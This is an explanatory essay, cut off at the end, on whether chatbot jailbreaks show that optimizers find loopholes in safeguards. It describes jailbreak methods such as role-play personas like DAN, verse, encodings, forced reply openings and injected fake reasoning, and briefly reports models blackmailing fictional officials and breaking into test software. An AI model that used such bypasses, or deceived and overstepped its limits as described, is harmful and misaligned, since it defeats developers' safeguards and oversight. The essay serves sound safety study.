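# Are chatbot jailbreaks evidence that optimizers find loopholes in safeguards?

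## What is a jailbreak, and why was it taken as a warning about advanced AI?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A safeguard is any measure against harmful output, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. The word "jailbreak" came into wide use after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and users began posting ways to make it answer questions that it normally declined, such as how to hotwire a car. Most of these users did it for fun, but some writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, took it seriously. They had argued for years that a strong enough search for a way around a rule will find one, and hobbyists had now gotten around a well-funded company's safeguards within a day.

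### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot starts out as a language model, a program that engineers train on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. In The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), the computer scientist Luis Ceze described this prediction as a very complex lookup of the most probable next word. At this stage the model has no general tendency to decline anything, so it continues text that explains a crime as it would any other text.

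Refusal comes from further training, and OpenAI (2022) described the steps for ChatGPT in its launch post. Human trainers first wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new replies without a human. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chatbot toward replies with high scores. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If trainers rank a polite refusal above instructions for making a weapon, the chatbot learns to refuse. Any training meant to teach refusal is called refusal training.

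The procedure makes some replies more likely and others less likely on inputs that resemble the ones in training, but it doesn't delete what the model learned earlier about weapons. OpenAI had already described a sign of this in its list of known limitations, where it wrote that the model could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the user slightly reworded the question. The company also wrote that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions".

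Developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful. ChatGPT launched with one, which OpenAI expected to miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. Adjusting a classifier to make fewer errors of one kind leads to more of the other. When Anthropic, a rival company, released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin", because a user who gets slightly past the blocking threshold reaches only material of little danger. The margin also causes ordinary programmers to have legitimate requests refused. Refusal training, classifiers, traffic monitoring and account bans are together known as a layered defense.

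### Measuring a jailbreak

Some jailbreaks unlock a single answer, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Developers look for both kinds by red-teaming, or attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that an attack gets answered. Anthropic reported that its first generation of "Constitutional Classifiers" cut this rate from 86% to 4.4%.

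Such percentages need to be compared with how often the model answers without a jailbreak. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and tested 55 of them on six models, with 390 forbidden questions and five attempts at each. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question rather than describing the topic in general terms. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the average prompt succeeded 68.5% of the time and the best one 99.8%. But the model answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak at all, because the list included subjects it seldom refused, like political lobbying and financial advice. The effect of jailbreaks is clearer on questions about illegal activity, where the success rate was 5.3% without a jailbreak, 51.7% with the average prompt and 100% with the best. An attacker who can choose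 will use the best prompt, so the average understates what they could get.

An attacker's options also depend on how much of the model they can see. Most users see only its replies. Someone who can read the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behavior, can calculate how each change to an input shifts the output. Researchers have used such calculations to generate jailbreaking text automatically. If a developer publishes the weights, an attacker may not need a jailbreak. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals from such models, users can switch off any classifiers, and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts.

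People still disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government placed export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic took the model offline for all users until July 1, though it maintained that weaker models could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, said it did not show any bypass of the safeguards, because the model had done the routine defensive work of finding and fixing bugs. Simon Willison collected her remarks on his blog. Around the same time, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of his own results, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that they did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. Schneier on Security's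 *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the opposite view.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort a working attack then requires, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest grade, even if it fully bypasses the safeguards. The scale is sensible for deciding which problem to fix first, but less suited to finding out whether people can get around a rule, because they can do so without gaining anything new.

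### The first year of jailbreaks and patches

By the end of ChatGPT's release day, users had found several ways around its safeguards. They asked the model to play a character without rules, wrapped the request in fiction, verse or code, claimed that a special testing mode was on, or wrote in odd styles and encodings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered examples in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* and noticed signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards. He concluded that if a system has an underlying capability, "a way to use that capability will be found". One day of evidence was thin support for such a general claim, but events over the following year supported it.

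The most famous case was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a persona that a 22-year-old student invented and posted on Reddit in December 2022. The Washington Post reported that within days some users found it no longer worked and suspected that OpenAI had intervened. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but its technology chief, Mira Murati, had told the newspaper that the company was updating the model every week. Users changed the wording until the trick worked again, and they numbered the new versions. According to Vice, DAN 5.0 appeared on February 4, 2023, and two successors followed on February 7, when OpenAI seemed to have added more filters. By April, according to Fortune (2023), visitors to one website were submitting jailbreaks and voting them up or down based on how well they worked.

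Users were searching for jailbreaks, though in a disorganized way. Shen and colleagues counted 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 803 user accounts between December 2022 and December 2023. Nearly four fifths of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Prompts that worked spread to other sites and acquired variants, while most of the others disappeared soon after they were posted. No one directed the search, but users' voting and copying still selected for prompts that worked.

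The same researchers tested the patches by running the old prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. Almost nothing changed between the March and June 2023 versions. With the November version, the average success rate fell from about 67% to 10%, and the rate for the best prompt from the main families fell from nearly 100% to 48%. The new version also refused to do simple sums when the question came inside an old jailbreak, which suggests that OpenAI had set up some part of the system to recognize the jailbreak text itself. Consistent with this, light rewording brought the best prompt back up to 86%, and it usually took fewer than ten tries to exceed the old success rate. But rewording brought the average prompt back to only 39% at most, so the patch had made jailbreaking harder for anyone who simply copied a prompt from the internet.

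### Why some writers saw a warning

The best-known argument that jailbreaks are a warning about advanced AI came within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that it is perhaps a bad thing "that the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs". He didn't much care whether a chatbot says offensive things, but it interested him that OpenAI did, that the company had put talented people and its best methods on the problem, and that requests in baby talk still worked.

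Alexander had three complaints about RLHF. The first was that it doesn't work very well, because it generalizes from a limited set of examples. He pointed to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that had tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. Redwood had to find and penalize some 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. He wrote that another 6,000 would perhaps halve it again, but the rate might never reach zero. His second complaint was that the training can cycle a model through different faults, since penalties for unhelpful answers encourage false ones and penalties for false answers encourage offensive ones. The third was that a future AI that understood its situation could behave well while its trainers watched and do as it liked afterwards.

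Jailbreaks give much support only to the first of these. Users who reworded DAN showed that refusal training left gaps between its examples. They did not show a model hiding its intentions, and Alexander himself thought ChatGPT was too dumb to try. OpenAI's lack of control over what users got out of its model is also quite different from a lack of control in which the model acts against everyone's wishes. The AI researcher Quintin Pope has objected to the alarmed reading for roughly this reason, arguing that a jailbroken chatbot is doing what its user asks.

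Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its immediate problem and perhaps, within months or years, to reach the ordinary standard of computer security, where "Mossad and a few obsessives can break it" and everyone else uses the product as intended. That prediction has held up well, but he worried about what would happen afterward, when a single failure could be disastrous or the AI itself isn't cooperating. He also doubted that greater intelligence would fix the problem by itself, and later testing supports him so far. UK AISI found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The developer's effort on defense seemed to matter much more.

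The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI since long before chatbots, makes a similar argument in a current memo, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. The memo says that anyone can jailbreak every AI to date "with just a few words", often within hours of its release. MIRI takes this as one of several signs that a chatbot's friendly manner reveals little about the underlying model. The memo's other evidence includes experiments in which models blackmailed fictional officials, and a case in which a model broke into the software running its own test. These don't involve jailbreaks and need to be judged separately.

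The word "all" in MIRI's claim is still fairly accurate, since UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025. "A few words" is out of date for the best-defended systems. AISI's experts got biological-weapons answers from one model in ten minutes with a publicly known trick, but a model released six months later took them over seven hours and a new technique. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though it thought someone would likely find one eventually.

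### The question

Alexander and MIRI both use what happened to chatbots to support a claim about far stronger systems. The claim is about optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects options that score high on some criterion. A student who tries a dozen prompts applies very little. A program that tries millions and keeps the best applies much more, and an advanced AI choosing actions to pursue its own goal might apply more still. Do jailbreaks raise the probability that strong optimization defeats safeguards, and by how much?

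Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows what an answer would require. Write H for the hypothesis that strong optimization generally defeats safeguards, and E for the record of jailbreaks. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H).

How much the jailbreak record should raise the probability of H depends heavily on how likely that record was if H is false. Suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks the record was 95% likely if H is true. If they think it was 80% likely even without H, because the early safeguards were crude and all new software has holes, the probability of H rises only from 50% to about 54%. If they think it was 20% likely without H, the probability rises to about 83%. The numbers are invented, but they show why two people can agree on every fact about DAN and still disagree about what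 it means. The simple tricks of 2022 are probably closer to the 80% case, since a weak safeguard would have failed whether or not a strong one can hold. Jailbreaks that survive years of serious spending on defense would be stronger evidence for H.

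## What did the older arguments about optimizers and loopholes claim?

The claim that strong optimization defeats safeguards comes from a few arguments that alignment writers developed in the 2010s. In most of them, an AI searches for the best way to achieve its objective, while its designers try to rule out the ways they wouldn't accept. Jailbreaks differ because a user does the searching and the model only replies. How much that difference matters depends on what the older arguments assumed.

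### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described a hypothetical in which programmers build a powerful AI to make people happy, and it decides to give everyone heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so the AI switches to another drug or trick that has nearly the same effect but avoids the penalty. Yudkowsky named this problem the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the option most similar to the forbidden one that is not itself forbidden.

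Suppose an agent scores three options at 10, 9.9 and 6, and its designers would accept only the one at 6. If they add a penalty that excludes the option at 10, the agent takes the one at 9.9. It loses only 1% of its score, and the designers still get an option they would reject. If they exclude that one too, the agent takes the option at 6. But high-scoring options tend to cluster, because whatever makes one score well is usually present in similar options too, and a realistic problem may have thousands of options between 9.9 and 6.

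In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat entered a naval wargame with fleets he had designed with his program Eurisko. Each side had to hold its fuel tenders back from battle, and Lenat's fleets used warships as tenders, so damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The rules allowed the swap, but players had only used it in desperation. The organizers changed the rules to slow it down, and Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship sank itself to keep the rest of the fleet agile. This is a single anecdote, but a wargame with a written rulebook should be easier to patch than the real world.

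Yudkowsky thought the problem was foreseeable when three conditions hold. First, there must be a search process that moves to another option meeting the same criterion when the best one becomes unavailable. Second, the domain must be rich, with too many neighboring options for anyone to be sure they have described them all. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, since a designer who bans the center square can check that none of the other eight works like the center. Third, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching it.

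Chatbots easily meet two of these conditions, because nobody can list every way of phrasing a request and no developer has an exact definition of a harmful reply. People outside the chatbot do the searching, such as the users who kept rewording DAN.

In Yudkowsky's story, the patches also appear to work for a while. The AI behaves in ways its programmers accept, and the trouble returns only when it gains new options. He allowed that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, didn't deceive them and let them edit its goals, though he wouldn't have relied on it. This delay before the patches fail makes the argument harder to test, because someone who believes it can count a failed patch as the predicted loophole and still say that a working patch will fail once the AI becomes more capable.

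The usual objection is that a capable system should learn the general rule from a few examples. If programmers forbid a cleaning robot to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, it would ideally infer that it shouldn't break any vases. Yudkowsky doubted that a set of labeled examples would pin down everything people mean by a bad outcome. He pointed out that "poisonous" is one word to a person, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated boundary. Refusal training depends on generalizing from examples, so its performance on unfamiliar requests is a fair test of the disagreement.

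Designers could also put the safeguard inside the objective. *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, an online discussion, recommended building an AI that doesn't want to break the rules, because blocking loopholes one at a time would never end. One participant replied that only some safeguards have this problem. Programmers could, for example, make an AI distrust any option it scores above a certain threshold and ask a human about it. In the example with three options, a threshold of 9 would catch both bad ones even if nobody had thought of them. But the designers would need to know where to set the threshold, and a loophole that scored 8.9 would still get through.

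### How small gaps add up

Suppose there are 1,000 equivalent loopholes, and the designers independently miss each one with probability 1%. The chance that they close all of them is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. On average, ten stay open. For even odds of closing them all, the designers would need a miss rate of about 0.07%.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that each loophole is covered independently. If one general rule covers either all 1,000 loopholes or none of them, the chance of covering them all is 99%. Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. A list of banned phrases is close to the independent case, while a model that recognizes a request for a weapon in any wording would be closer to the single-rule case. OpenAI's November 2023 patch to GPT-3.5 was probably nearer to the list, since light rewording undid much of its effect.

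Correlated failures can also hurt the defender. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, a philanthropist called Amber suggests protecting a password file by encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else. Coral, a computer security professional, asks whether seven keys in seven places would be practically unbreakable. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of getting each key, the chance of getting all seven would be one in ten million. But a thief who has the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can then read the rest. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of several layers of defense makes the same assumption as Amber, that the layers fail independently.

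### The security mindset

Amber's proposal is an example of what the dialogue calls ordinary paranoia, which means imagining particular attacks and blocking them. Yudkowsky contrasted it with the security mindset, a term he took from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier described this mindset as thinking about how things can be made to fail, rather than how to make them work. When he read about a liquid that people could paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

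Yudkowsky used the dialogue to explain why a good record in normal use is poor evidence of security. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10^2,400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, that is still only one in 10^2,300, and a program given a billion random inputs a second wouldn't hit one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may find one anyway. Coral says "the 'adversary' part" matters less than "the optimization part", because something is selecting for the rare inputs instead of stumbling on them.

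Coral also says that if a program has no bad inputs, it doesn't matter how clever the attacker is, so she advises removing the weakness where possible. For example, a system can store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that can confirm a guess but can't practically be turned back into the password. That system stays fairly safe even if a thief reads the file. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent would be a model that never learned how to make the weapon, rather than one that has learned to refuse.

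Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, applied the comparison to AI in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk he gave at Google and published in 2017. A program may have a dozen flaws that are each harmless in ordinary use, but an intelligent attacker can find them all and chain them together. Soares argued that an AI looking for the best way to meet an objective would put similar strain on its design, since the highest scores often lie in extreme situations the designers never imagined.

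*AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment ideas, adds that a bridge engineer needs to find one design that stays up, while a security engineer needs a design that survives every attack its opponents can think of. A record of failed attacks is only probabilistic evidence that the next one will fail too.

The same page describes AIXI, a theoretical AI by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train AIXI. His student Nick Hay and others pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal than by doing what its creators wanted. AIXI would still be working as designed, because its only goal is to maximize the reward.

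Arbital also limits the comparison, because an AI shouldn't be an adversary at all if its designers succeed. The first line of defense is therefore an AI that isn't looking for a way around them. According to the page, people probably couldn't hold off a far more intelligent opponent by building stronger defenses. Making a chatbot reliably block human attackers would therefore solve a different problem from the one these writers most wanted to solve.

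### How optimization amplifies small errors

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, gave the simplest mathematical version of the argument in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). A number drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant's figure is 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) The largest of a million such numbers is almost certain to exceed 4.

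If each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Here that is about 3% for 1,000 draws, 27% for 10,000 and 96% for 100,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 could easily conclude that numbers above 4 don't occur. The same formula would describe jailbreaking if every attempt had the same small, independent chance of success. But fifty variations on one idea aren't fifty independent draws, and if p is zero, no number of attempts will succeed.

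Garrabrant's other example is about slightly wrong goals. Someone generates random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the one picked is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1. With a million, it's almost certainly near 1, because that end is slightly further away. If the rule used 0.501 instead, it would almost certainly be near 0. An error of 0.002 in the criterion hardly matters when the selection is weak, but it reverses the result when the selection is strong.

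Garrabrant concluded that designers working with strong optimization need precision closer to a mathematician's, though he didn't demand certainty that a system is safe. He stressed that any optimization distorts small probabilities, even without an adversary. Some readers thought he had generalized too far. Odd cases matter only if they score best or can be exploited, which depends on the problem.

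The puzzle at the start of the essay illustrates this limit. The number 82,000 is written with only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody had found a number above 2 that has this property in base 6 as well, and Garrabrant thought it safe to bet that none exists. One reviewer of *Optimization Amplifies* remarked that a superintelligence wouldn't change that fact.

### Goodhart's law

A related idea is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code and so made lines of code a worse guide to productivity. Similarly, if regulators judge banks by one exact definition of capital reserves, accountants will arrange the balance sheet to score well on it.

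In AI the measure is often a proxy, a stand-in that a computer can score, such as the reward model OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality of an option plus a random error, and that both have the same bell-shaped spread around zero. An option that scores 4 then has, on average, a true quality of 2 and an error of 2. Picking high-scoring options still helps, but their true quality averages only half their score. If large errors are much more common than large differences in quality, most of the top-ranked options will be there because of errors. Arbital uses the name "Goodhart's Curse" for this tendency of optimization to select options whose proxy scores overstate their true value.

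Leaving something out of the objective can do the same damage. Soares imagined the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia* running a program that scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might raise the probability a little, and flooding the workshop doesn't lower the score. Soares also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general warning that a system whose objective ignores some variables will often push them to extreme values.

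The examples are persuasive, but they don't show how bad the results will be. IBM made incentives worse by paying for lines of code, but this didn't ruin the company. The 2026 philosophy paper *against proxy* agrees that something is going wrong in cases like these but finds it "not entirely clear what the problem is".

### Does the optimizer have to be hostile?

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a 2019 post, argued that AI developers could end up creating their own adversaries, whereas writers who compared AI safety with computer security sometimes sounded as if they expected AI systems to be enemies from the start. The post also argued that making a system more useful or easier to inspect wouldn't necessarily make it secure. It compared this to a prison where staff start watching the inmates work in one building, and the inmates work better there but dig their tunnel in the next building.

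In the discussion that followed, one participant distinguished two kinds of optimization that the security comparison tends to conflate. Loophole-finding optimization picks whatever scores best, and exploits a gap in a safeguard only because doing so scores well. Adversarial optimization targets the safeguard itself, and can involve hiding from the people who maintain it or changing tactics when they respond. The participant thought the main worry was loophole-finding, and that a serious failure to deal with it would likely produce adversaries.

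Soares gave an example of an optimizer that could not have been hostile, because it had no concept of its designers. Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on the motherboard as a radio, which picked up a signal from the test device and played it back, and left the chip's capacitor unused.

The broom shows how an indifferent optimizer could become an adversarial one. A sufficiently capable broom could predict that being switched off would lower its score, and it would then try to prevent that as part of filling the cauldron. Most jailbreakers are already adversarial optimizers, since they know that the safeguard exists and set out to defeat it. Jailbreaks can show what determined attackers achieve, but inferring what an indifferent search would find requires a separate argument.

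One commenter on Arbital thought the security comparison went too far. The commenter found it reasonable to assume that a system built to maximize something might do so very well, but much more speculative that ordinary training could produce a malicious superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a system trained for one goal will by default pursue a somewhat different one, and that an advanced system might pretend otherwise. Jailbreaks do little to settle that dispute, because the user supplies the goal.

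### Five claims to test separately

Put together, these arguments make a case that advanced AI could defeat the safeguards meant to control it. The case has at least five parts:

1. Safeguards leave gaps.
2. Search finds the gaps.
3. More search finds more of them.
4. The AI itself does the searching.
5. People cannot correct the failures in time.

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. A cipher always has a gap in the sense that the right key opens it, but a well-made cipher has so many possible keys that no practical search will find the right one. A safeguard might likewise have gaps that would take an impractical amount of effort to find. The returns to effort could also level off if attackers soon find the easy gaps and developers close them faster than new ones turn up.

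In his reply to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned the claims about the AI's own behavior and about correction. He wrote that AI systems might be very capable without having explicit goals, or that people might use each generation of AI to help align the next, so that nobody ever faces an optimizer far stronger than themselves. He also listed the possibility that quick fixes turn out to be enough, but he disliked that argument because it's unclear what counts as a quick fix. He agreed that developers would need very low failure rates, but thought they should aim to avoid powerful adversarial optimization.

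In a 2019 debate, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that developers could add new terms to an AI's objective to prevent unforeseen bad behavior. Soares took the opposite view and compared advanced AI to a space probe. Engineers can send a probe new software only while its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs updates all work, so they can't fix a fault in any of those parts. He argued that some parts of a smarter-than-human system likewise have to work on the first real deployment. So far, chatbot companies are in the situation LeCun described, since they can patch their models every week and survive a bad reply.

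The general hypothesis that strong optimization defeats safeguards needs only the three claims about gaps and search, while the danger from an AI acting on its own needs all five. Suppose someone gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. If jailbreaks proved the three claims about gaps and search, that chance would rise to 64%. Further jailbreaks could raise it only if they were also evidence about what the AI does or whether people can correct it. The numbers are invented, but a similar limit applies to anyone who isn't already sure of those other two claims.

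### What would count as evidence

The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, P(E given H) / P(E given not-H), is the probability of an observation E if a claim H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. The observation supports the claim if the ratio is greater than 1, counts against it if the ratio is less than 1, and does neither if the ratio is exactly 1, however alarming the observation is.

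The same jailbreak can have very different likelihood ratios for different claims. DAN's success proved that OpenAI's safeguards had a gap, because it couldn't have worked without one. It is much weaker evidence that more search finds more gaps, since testing that requires comparing small and large efforts against the same safeguards. A student would have been about as likely to invent DAN whether or not future AI systems will search for ways around their own safeguards, so the ratio for that claim is close to 1. OpenAI's patches are probably also weak evidence against the older argument about correction, with a ratio not far from 1, because Yudkowsky's story also has early patches that appear to work.

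Failed attacks are evidence too. If skilled testers spend 1,000 hours attacking a well-defended model, someone might expect them to succeed with probability 90% if more search reliably finds a way through, and 60% if it doesn't. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability that search reliably works from 50% to 60%. A failure has a ratio of 10/40, or 0.25, which lowers it from 50% to 20%. The failure is more informative because a success was likely either way, but outsiders are less likely to hear about it, since people seldom post prompts that didn't work.

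## Why do simple tricks get past safety training?

Many well-known jailbreaks took very little searching to find. Users found several on the day ChatGPT came out by trying whatever occurred to them. If a safeguard fails the first time someone words a request oddly, shallow safety training may be enough to explain the failure, without strong optimization.

### How little search is enough

Putting a harmful request into verse is one simple trick that often works. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as poems and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies, without revising the ones that failed. The 20 poems they prepared by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average. When they had another model turn 1,200 standard test requests into verse in one step, about 43%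 succeeded. They counted any reply that went along with a harmful request as a success, even if it contained no useful details, but plain versions of the requests succeeded much less often.

Models refused dangerous requests less often when they controlled robots, even without a trick. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. When a user asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused 18% to 25% of the time, depending on the controls. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none when it controlled a physical robot.

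Part of the drop came from poor perception. One task led the robot to stab a baby doll, and GPT-6 Sol never recognized it as a doll. But Sun and colleagues also ran simulated trials in which the prompt listed the objects by name. On three of the tasks, the models refused 172 out of 210 times when they only had to write a plan for the robot, but never when they had to carry it out. Each task had only one wording, and another model judged the simulated results, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 82% to zero.

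A simple trick can still come from a long search, as the later versions of DAN did. Researchers also tend to publish the attacks that succeed, so the number of attempts in a published test may understate the effort spent finding the attack. This is less of a concern for the robot study, because it used little or no adversarial prompting.

### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

The best-known explanation is competing objectives, proposed in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Developers train a chatbot to do several things, including continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by breaking a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way.

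Another proposed explanation is mismatched generalization: a model's abilities cover more kinds of input than its safety training does. For example, a model may learn an unusual text encoding from the internet and follow harmful instructions written in it because its safety training included no examples of refusing encoded requests.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods, most of them built from these two ideas, on models that included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own red-teaming. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. With the best method against each model, GPT-4 answered 94% and Claude answered 84%. For every request, at least one of 28 methods worked, and 28 is a very small number for a computer to search through.

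They also tested whether the attacks worked for the reasons they proposed. One attack told GPT-4 how to begin its reply and succeeded on 22% of requests. When the required opening was a neutral greeting instead, the rate fell to 6%. Another attack set rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and its success rate fell from 25% to zero when they reversed the rules. The samples are small (22% of 32 requests is seven), but both results fit the explanation.

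Claude's results also resemble the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. Claude even refused a harmless question when it was placed in the same role-play prompts. But other kinds of attack still worked, so the training had blocked role-play attacks without teaching Claude to recognize the same request in another form.

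Wei and colleagues expected larger models to gain new weaknesses along with new skills. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests, while GPT-4 understood them and answered 34% of the harmful ones. But role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. These mixed results are consistent with UK AISI's later finding that capability and resistance to attack are almost unrelated.

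The companies hadn't published their training methods, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for these failures were not understood well enough. Researchers have since learned more by looking inside models whose weights are public.

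### Refusals that are a few words deep

A model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × P(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) × …

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reported that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in a response. It makes the model likely to open with a refusal, but leaves the probabilities of later tokens close to what they were before. Raising the probability of a refusal opening in a model with no safety training made it score about as safe as a model with full safety training.

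Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time when asked for something harmful, but gives a full answer 95% of the time when it opens agreeably. It then answers about 1% of direct requests and looks very safe in testing. An attacker who can make it open agreeably will succeed 95% of the time. These hypothetical numbers illustrate how one trick can undo a refusal rate that took a lot of training to reach.

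*ShallowDefend* (2026) still accepts this diagnosis and tries to move the model's decision into a short assessment before the answer. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a small open model and linked its fragile refusals to training examples that all began in much the same way. More varied openings made refusal harder to remove. However, Labunets tested an attack that alters the model's internal activity, and defenses against that won't necessarily stop a cleverly worded prompt.

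### Mistaking who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found another way training can be shallow. A chatbot receives its developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text. Markers around each part show where it came from, and the model should give some parts more authority than others. It normally relies on its own reasoning.

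Ye and colleagues had one model write fake reasoning in the style of the model they were attacking, including a justification for answering, and put it in the user's message. They made one attempt per request, with no revisions. On 313 harmful requests, standard jailbreaks had succeeded 0% to 4% of the time against six OpenAI models. The fake reasoning succeeded 17% to 52% of the time against the GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time against the others.

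Jailbreaks that gave a plausible justification succeeded 63% of the time, and those that gave an absurd one, such as the color of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time. The style of the justification mattered far more than its quality. When Ye and colleagues kept the argument but rewrote it so that it no longer sounded like the model's reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

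They then measured whether the models had mistaken the text for their own. They trained a probe, a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity, on identical passages inside different markers, so it could learn only the markers' effect on that activity. On average, the probe gave the fake reasoning a 79% probability of being the model's own, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest probabilities and 90% in the group with the highest.

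Ye and colleagues concluded that models resist familiar attacks by memorizing what those attacks look like, instead of by tracking who wrote what. They probed only four moderate-sized models, so the largest ones may differ. A model can do well in training by relying on style because, in ordinary conversations, a user's messages nearly always sound like a user and also carry the user's marker. Relying on style becomes a problem only when someone deliberately writes text whose style doesn't match its marker.

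### Did the models learn the wrong rule?

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a February 2026 post by Jeremy Andreoletti on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, argued against the view that a capable model will pick up ordinary human values because its training text is full of them. If that view were right, "don't help people cause serious harm" should be one of the easiest rules to learn. It's simple, it appears everywhere in human writing, and companies with strong reasons to stop jailbreaks have spent years reinforcing it.

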